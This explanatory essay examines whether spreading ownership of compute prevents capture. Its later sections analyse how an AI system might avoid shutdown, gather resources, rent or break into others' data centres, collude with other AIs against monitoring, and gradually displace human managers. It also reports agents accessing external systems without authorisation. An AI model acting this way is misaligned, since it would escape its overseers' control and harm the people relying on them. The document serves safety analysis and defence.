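Bitcoin's designers wanted thousands of independent computer owners, called miners, to process payments without a bank. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions, and the winner gets a reward. The network adds about 52,560 blocks a year, so a miner with a hundred-thousandth of its computing power would win about once every two years. Most miners therefore join a pool, which combines their work and pays each one a small, regular share of the rewards. In most pools, the operator chooses which transactions go into a block.

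Ownership of Bitcoin mining machines can be spread much more widely than control over what goes into blocks. The pseudonymous developer 0xB10C found in *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* that six pools mined more than 95 per cent of blocks. Several small pools also appeared to use block contents chosen by a larger one, AntPool, so counting pools by name overstates how many make their own decisions.

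Miners keep their machines, however, and can switch pools within minutes. In June 2014 a pool called GHash.IO briefly reached about half of Bitcoin's computing power. Many miners left, and the operator promised to stay below 40 per cent. Towns that hired one company to run their data centres would have less protection if their contracts lasted 15 years, or if nobody else knew how to operate the sites.

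Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) use blockchain software to let members vote on shared funds and rules. A member's voting power usually depends on how many tokens they own. *Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of how DAOs work in practice. In one study of 342 DAOs, voters who each cast more than 5 per cent of the votes on a proposal together held 76.2 per cent of the voting power. Average turnout was 6.3 per cent, compared with 70 to 80 per cent at ordinary companies. A study of 872 DAOs found that in 7.5 per cent of them, the project's developers, administrators and other insiders typically had enough votes to decide matters alone.

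Tokens are easy to trade, so an outsider can acquire control just long enough to win one vote. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed enough cryptocurrency to control a vote at Beanstalk DAO, passed a proposal that drained its funds, and repaid the loan in the same transaction. Balietti and colleagues put the theft at $182 million. In 2024 a trader known as Humpy bought enough tokens in Compound, a lending service, to pass a proposal that would have sent some of its reserves to a vault he controlled. He dropped the plan after other members negotiated with him.

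Token votes are an extreme case, because tokens can be bought much faster than a data centre or power station. But low turnout is common wherever many people each own a little, and it lets a small organised group decide for everyone.

### Depending on one supplier

A national computing centre can own its machines and still need a foreign company to keep them useful. How much harm a supplier can do depends on what it provides:

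| What the supplier withholds | What happens to the computing centre |
| --- | --- |
| A cloud account | Work stops at once |
| Software that needs a paid licence | Work that relies on it stops when the licence ends |
| Security fixes and other updates | The machines keep running but become easier to hack and can't use some new software |
| Replacement parts | Capacity shrinks as parts fail |
| New chips | The centre falls behind over several years |

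The Llama 3 training run described earlier gives a rough idea of how quickly capacity might shrink. Meta blamed 148 of the interruptions on faulty chips. If each of those chips had needed replacing, the failure rate would have been about 6 per cent a year. A centre with 10,000 chips and no spares would still have about 8,300 after three years. The loss could be smaller, because engineers can repair some faults and the centre could stockpile spare chips for a few per cent of the machine's cost.

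The supplier's government may be able to order all of these refusals. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American toolmakers quickly withdrew the engineers who serviced the machines already installed at the Chinese memory company YMTC. In 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole.

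A hidden switch inside the chips would be worse, since it could stop a centre that had prepared for every other refusal. Nvidia says its chips have none. Peterson and colleagues thought it likely that the US National Security Agency had secretly ordered Intel and AMD to put "trap doors" in their processors, but they had no direct evidence and inferred this from the agency's secret demands on software companies. IBM publicly said it would not comply with such orders.

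Peterson and colleagues describe a way to make tampering much harder. Engineers would run an openly published processor design on reprogrammable chips and arrange its circuits differently on each one, so that a saboteur couldn't know where to interfere. But these chips would do at most a tenth as much work as ordinary ones, which makes them far too slow for training large models. That loss of speed might be acceptable for a small machine that protects the passwords and permissions for the rest.

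Buying from several suppliers is cheaper but works only where there are several. A centre could buy chips from both Nvidia and AMD and pay programmers to make its software run on each. This would make it safer from a decision by either company. But TSMC makes the advanced chips for both companies, and the US government can give orders to both.

### When local elites take over

Dividing control among towns and villages can give it to whoever dominates each one. Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee analyse this danger in *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000). In their model, two parties compete for votes. Well-informed voters choose the party whose policies they prefer, while campaign advertising sways the others. Rich people pay for the advertising in exchange for policies that favour them.

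In a simplified version, a share *u* of poor voters is uninformed. A politician gives the average poor person's interests a weight of 1 − *u*, since only informed voters react to policy, and gives a rich donor's interests a weight of 1 + *u*, because donations buy more votes when more voters are uninformed. The donor's interests count 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 times as much as the average poor person's if *u* is 0.2, and 1.6 / 0.4 = 4 times as much if *u* is 0.6.

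Bardhan and Mookherjee argue that either local or national government can be easier to capture, depending on conditions. Local government is easier to capture if local voters know less about what officials do or the local rich can organise easily, and national government is easier to capture if its campaigns depend more on expensive advertising. Moving power to local governments should therefore reduce capture in places with informed voters and little inequality, and increase it in very unequal ones.

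Uganda had one of the clearest cases of local capture. In the early 1990s, the national government sent districts money for books and other primary school expenses. Ritva Reinikka and Jakob Svensson surveyed schools and found that they received only 13 per cent of it on average. Most got nothing because local officials and politicians kept the money, and schools in richer communities got more than those in poor ones.

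Capture is sometimes much less serious. Vivi Alatas and colleagues studied Indonesian welfare programmes and found that village officials and their relatives were somewhat more likely to receive certain benefits. But ending this favouritism would have increased the programmes' benefit to society by less than 1 per cent, partly because most village elites were not much richer than their neighbours. A data centre worth billions would create a far stronger incentive for capture than a welfare payment.

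People don't need to be rich to capture a local institution. In a Cosmos Institute essay, Chalmers points out that activists, academics and professional organisers are more likely than other residents to attend meetings about AI. Proposals for community control often lack any way to stop such a minority from speaking for everyone.

A large developer could also capture several councils separately, by becoming the biggest taxpayer in each county and paying for local campaigns. Loudoun County's vote to pause new data centres suggests that councils can still refuse an industry that brings in a lot of tax. Refusing would be harder for a poorer county with one large employer.

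### Defences and what they cost

| Kind of capture | Defence | Price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sale | Limits on resale | Owners can't raise money from their shares or leave a badly run company |
| Sale | Gradual release from a trust | Trustees have control in the meantime |
| Sale | A cap on each owner's share | Someone must find out who really controls each share |
| Delegation | One vote per person | Someone must check identities, and turnout may stay low |
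| Dependence | Several suppliers | Duplicate equipment, software work and training |
| Local capture | Outside audit | Auditors' pay, and the risk that someone captures the auditor |

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 shows that resale limits can last. It gave Alaska Natives about 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion, held through more than 200 regional and village corporations. Shareholders couldn't sell their shares for twenty years. Before that period ended, Congress extended the ban indefinitely, but let each corporation's shareholders vote to lift it. The ban kept outsiders from gaining control of the land by buying shares. But it also prevents shareholders who need money from selling, and children born after 1971 didn't automatically receive shares.

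Releasing shares gradually only delays capture. If a trust releases a tenth of the shares each year and everyone sells immediately, a buyer needs six years to get a majority. The delay gives the public time to notice and respond, and also protects the inexperienced owners that Peterson and colleagues had in mind. This protection fails if owners can sign away their future shares, so courts would have to refuse to enforce such contracts.

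Giving each person one vote stops a rich member from buying a majority, but it doesn't fix low turnout. In a cooperative with 1,000 members and the DAOs' average turnout of 6.3 per cent, 63 people vote and 32 votes are enough to win. Requiring a minimum turnout would help, although opponents could then block a decision by not voting. Online groups also need to check identities, because one person can open hundreds of accounts, but whoever runs the checks can exclude people.

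The evidence for outside audit is better. Benjamin Olken ran an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. The usual chance of a government audit was about 4 per cent, but some villages learned that auditors would certainly inspect their project. Olken had engineers dig samples from the finished roads to estimate how much material the builders had used. The threat of an audit reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Inviting more villagers to meetings about the project had little effect on average.

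Publishing the figures can help too. After Uganda's government began publishing in newspapers the amounts it sent to each district, the share of the money that did not reach schools fell from about 80 per cent in 1995 to under 20 per cent in 2001, though other reforms may have contributed. The same approach might work for compute if governments published who controls each large data centre and who uses it.

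### Who controls the enforcer

An ownership cap works only if someone can investigate the world's richest companies and make them sell. Anyone with the power to do that could also use it to weaken rivals or take the assets. Peterson and colleagues quote Madison on this difficulty, who wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself.

An enforcer can end up serving those it should restrain. Boycko and colleagues report that officials and managers who feared competition had captured Russia's antimonopoly committee. The committee tried to stop the privatisation of companies with market power and argued for merging firms into monopolies, saying that their prices would be easier to regulate. Many local governments used licensing rules to keep new competitors out.

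A system without an official enforcer can face the same problem. In 2016 a hacker took about $60 million from The DAO, an early organisation on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's developers and most of its users adopted new software that reversed the theft. Peterson and colleagues consider this a terrible precedent, because a community able to cancel a theft can also cancel an honest transaction. Users who objected kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. Owners of compute could not split off in this way, because they can't copy a data centre as they can software.

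Constitutional designers usually respond by splitting the enforcer's powers. One body writes the rules, another investigates, and a court decides on punishment. Each has its own budget and fixed terms of office so that the others can't easily threaten it. Chalmers adds that it is harder for a company to capture many professional bodies, insurers and public buyers than to capture one regulator.

Suppose three agencies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of being under a company's influence. If any of them can investigate and publish what it finds, the company can hide a breach of the cap only by influencing all three, which has a 0.8 per cent chance of happening. Letting any one agency force a sale would be much riskier. If rivals had the same 20 per cent chance of influencing each agency, they would have a 49 per cent chance of being able to use at least one to break up an innocent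 company. Requiring two agencies to agree reduces that chance to about 10 per cent, but the company then has about a 10 per cent chance of being able to block a justified sale.

Formal powers are not enough if people don't expect one another to follow the rules. In *Property Rights in Context*, Woodruff (2003) compares how far companies obeyed the law in Poland and Russia after privatisation, and argues that enforcement alone doesn't explain the difference. He likens breaking the rules in Poland to driving on the wrong side of the road, and in Russia to speeding. On this view, a cap would work only if most owners regarded breaking it as unthinkable, because no agency could police them all.

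Peterson and colleagues take encouragement from the US constitution, which they think kept most of its integrity for its first 150 years. But they chose it as an example of success. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions since 1789 had typically lasted only about 19 years.

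## Whether the safeguard works against an AI system

Divided control might also have to restrain an AI system that pursues its own goals. Such a system could run many copies of itself and use other people's machines, so a list of owners may be little help in working out what it controls.

### Why an AI system might seek resources

The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro made one of the best-known arguments that AI systems would seek power. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers explicitly counteracted this. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it would then play no more games. More computing power would help it play better. *Rational agents have universal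 drives* (2013) extends the example to breaking into computers and robbing banks.

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of this argument into a theorem. It models the world as a set of states, each with a reward for the AI. An optimal AI makes the choices that earn it the most reward over time. The theorem is about which choices are optimal under most ways of assigning these rewards.

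Suppose an AI can either accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state for ever, or stay on and settle in any of three other states. If four different rewards are assigned at random, one to each state, shutdown gets the highest reward in a quarter of the possible assignments. An optimal AI that cares about the long run therefore avoids shutdown in the other three-quarters. With 99 other states, it avoids shutdown in 99 per cent of assignments. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the video game Pac-Man, where staying alive keeps thousands of endings possible, compared with only one for dying immediately.

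They measure the power an AI has in state *s* by how well it could do, on average, across many possible goals:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total reward the AI can expect when it starts in state *s*, R(s) is the reward for being in that state, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an AI stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An AI that can move at once to either of two states, and stay in the better one, has a power of 2/3. With *n* such states, its power is n/(n + 1).

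The theorem makes the strong assumptions that the world has a finite number of states, that the AI can see exactly which one it is in, and that it always chooses optimally. "Most" also counts every way of assigning rewards to states equally, although developers try to pick good rewards. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal systems would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

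A follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the argument to systems that choose imperfectly. Turner has since said that the first paper wrongly treats reward as what a trained AI pursues. Training reinforces behaviour that earns reward, but the resulting model may pursue something else, or may not pursue anything consistently.

### Does this apply to trained models?

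An AI may not try to seize power even if power would be useful to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To show that AI threatens humanity, someone arguing from instrumental convergence must show that many systems would want power enough to disempower everyone else to get it.

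Thorstad also shows that the counting argument can easily give the opposite result. Suppose the single shutdown state is replaced with a network of nine harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, that the AI can never leave. If three states remain outside, the highest reward falls in the harmless network in three-quarters of random reward assignments, so most optimal systems would go there and stay. If that seems absurd because the nine states are so alike, then counting states is a poor guide to how optimal systems behave.

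The few experiments on trained models give mixed results. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, saved at different points in its later training. Each version was given the same 76 tasks, which invited behaviour such as evading shutdown, hacking or hiding unwanted actions. Another AI model judged whether each answer showed reasoning towards such behaviour.

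| Stage of training | Answers judged to show such reasoning, out of 76 |
| --- | --- |
| After learning from example answers | 19 (25%) |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 29 (38%) |
| Early in reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers | 35 (46%) |
| Final model | 9 (12%) |

Reinforcement learning didn't steadily increase power-seeking answers in this model. A larger model in the same family also ended with a lower rate than it started with. But a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of answers on average, and 55 per cent at the peak. The test also measured what the model wrote, not what it would do with real machines and money.

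In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the argument that they will, but doubts that it predicts much. Suppose one choice lets an AI later pick outcome A or B, and another lets it pick C or D. No one can tell which choice gives the AI more power without knowing which outcomes it prefers. The argument is more predictive when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome it preferred.

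If Tarsney is right, dividing control could weaken an AI system's reason to seek power as well as its ability to get it, because an AI that can't come close to absolute power has less to gain from trying.

### Using machines that belong to others

An AI system can use compute without owning it. Renting a thousand H100 chips at $2.50 an hour each costs about $22 million a year, which a system could earn by trading or doing paid work. It could set up a company to sign the contracts, or pay people to rent the chips for it. Suppliers can deny the system compute only if they know who the real customer is.

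An AI system might also use machines without permission. In 2026, leading developers' own AI agents accessed external computer systems without authorisation. An intruder can take control of a data centre from its legal owner, so security matters more than legal title.

Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of breaking through any one owner's security. If ten equal owners protect their machines independently, the chance that it gets into at least six is about 0.6 per cent. If all ten use the same security software, a single flaw could let the AI into all of them, so the chance is 20 per cent. The 0.6 per cent figure may be too low, because an AI that takes over a few data centres can use them to attack the rest.

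Shared security software has already caused widespread failures by accident. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

Peterson and colleagues recommend capability-based security, which gives each program only the permissions it needs. An attacker who broke into the program that controls a data centre's cooling, for example, couldn't use it to reach customers' files. Because replacing all existing software at once would be impractical, they suggest building secure systems alongside the old ones and switching over gradually, much as building codes require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate.

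### When ten owners run one model

Owners who let AI run their data centres may all choose the same model. If that model has a 10 per cent chance of acting badly, ten owners provide no more protection than one, because the chance of joint failure is 10 per cent, compared with 0.015 per cent for ten independent holders.

Using a few models helps, but the number of models matters more than the number of owners. Suppose four of ten owners use one model, three use a second and three use a third. Any two models acting badly would affect a majority of owners. The chance of that is 2.8 per cent, the same as for three owners with a model each, and almost 200 times the chance for ten owners with independent models.

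Nobody seems to publish how many organisations rely on each model, but spending gives a rough idea. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88 per cent of what businesses spent on access to language models in 2025. However, a company can use several models, and spending doesn't show which decisions the company leaves to them.

Models from different companies can also share flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Buying from several companies therefore doesn't guarantee independence, although these were mostly ordinary test questions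 and the figure doesn't measure how often models would share a tendency to seek power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that failures of essential institutions could also become correlated if those institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure.

Sharing one very well-tested model could be safer than using separate ones. If the ten owners pooled their safety work and cut the model's risk of acting badly from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that at least one owner's AI acted badly would fall from 65 per cent to 1 per cent. But the chance that a majority would fail together would also be 1 per cent, nearly 70 times as high as with ten independent models. Sharing is therefore safer if one bad system can cause a catastrophe, but not if a majority must fail together to cause one.

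### Whether AI systems would collude

Different AI systems could watch one another and report any attempt to take over. Drexler proposed such checks in *Engines of Creation* and returned to them in a 2022 essay, *Applying superintelligence without collusion*, which argues that AI systems won't automatically collude. Developers can train them differently, give them competing tasks, limit what they remember and reward them for exposing a plot.

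A plot among many systems can fail if just one reports it. If ten systems each have an independent 70 per cent chance of keeping quiet, all ten will keep quiet only 2.8 per cent of the time. But ten copies of one model might all make the same choice, in which case the plot would stay secret 70 per cent of the time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued the opposite earlier that year in *AGI Ruin*. He expects sufficiently intelligent systems to coordinate by reasoning about one another's code, and so probably behave like a single agent. Human plotters always risk betrayal because they can't read each other's minds, but a program could avoid that risk by cooperating only with exact copies of itself.

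Researchers have also designed simple programs that cooperate with differently written ones if they can prove that the others will cooperate too. Nobody can yet prove anything comparable about a model with billions of weights, so trust would probably be harder to establish between different models than between copies of the same model. Better tools for inspecting models could remove that obstacle, but people also want those tools for detecting dangerous goals.

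AI systems may not need an explicit agreement to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any seller that undercut the others. The effect was weaker with three or four sellers than with two, but it persisted. This is only limited evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because setting a price is much simpler than taking over data centres and the programs played the same game many times.

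People might still be able to set AI systems against one another. If two powerful systems were evenly matched, human help could decide which one won, so each would have a reason to treat people well. But the systems might instead divide the resources between themselves, particularly if they no longer needed people to run power stations or repair chips.

### Losing control without a takeover

Divided ownership could fail even if no AI system seeks power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) share Drago and Laine's worry that powerful organisations will stop needing people. They add that competition pushes each organisation to hand more decisions to AI, and cite Critch and Russell's (2023) warning that companies would automate to work faster, then prefer dealing with other automated companies for the same reason.

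Suppose ten equal data-centre owners compete. Five let AI make all their decisions, and five keep people in charge. If the automated owners' capacity grows by 10 per cent a year relative to the others', they will have 72 per cent of the total after ten years. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) would be about 1,200, well below the threshold for a highly concentrated market, and it would still take at least four owners to control a majority of capacity. Neither measure would show that AI now makes the decisions for most of the capacity.

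Horizontal division, which splits control among competing owners, may even speed up the replacement of human managers with AI. A monopolist can keep slower human managers without losing customers to a rival, but an owner with nine rivals risks losing customers if it does the same. If all ten owners agreed to keep people in charge, none would be at a disadvantage, but they would need a way to check that everyone complied.

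In *All Watched Over*, Barak accepts that people will be tempted to give AI more control for economic or military advantage. He doubts that markets will force them to, because an economy is ultimately about what humans value. But a company could satisfy human customers without any human deciding how it uses its data centres. And if most of its customers were automated companies, human preferences would affect its decisions less directly.

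*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. If governments and markets stopped working properly, the chip supply chain might break down and AI progress might stall before people lost control permanently.

Delegation is also reversible at first. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic way of restoring it. An owner that can replace its AI, overrule it and change its rules has delegated work without giving up control. Delegation becomes dangerous when the staff who knew how to run the site have left and nobody can take over from the AI.

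### What to divide besides ownership

To restrain an AI system, owners need to use different models and separate security as well as hold separate shares. One way to check is to calculate the minimum controlling coalition for each of these. Here is an example with ten equal owners:

| What is counted | Shares of the compute | Minimum controlling coalition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owners | Ten with 10% each | 6 |
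| AI models that run the data centres | 40%, 30% and 30% | 2 |
| Security products | 70% and 30% | 1 |

An intruder that defeats the more common security product gets 70 per cent of the compute, even though ownership looks well divided. Replacing that product at some of the sites would protect this group more than adding an eleventh owner. The owners should also test whether their models make the same mistakes, since models with different brand names can have the same flaws.

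People must also be able to cut off the electricity. The switch should be a physical one that no software can override, and it must stop the backup generators and batteries too. The grid also needs protection from cyberattack. Peterson and colleagues considered the US grid highly vulnerable, and called upgrading its software by far the most urgent of their recommendations.

Switching off one site won't stop an AI that has copies elsewhere. But Kryś and colleagues point out that advanced models usually run on large clusters, which give authorities a place to intervene. Owners could agree in advance on what evidence would make them all shut down a model, and rehearse the shutdown. They would need sources of information that the model doesn't control, because it could otherwise hide the evidence.

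The people who can shut down an AI system may not dare to do so if hospitals, banks and power stations can't work without it. Essential services therefore need staff and equipment that can keep them running while the AI is off.
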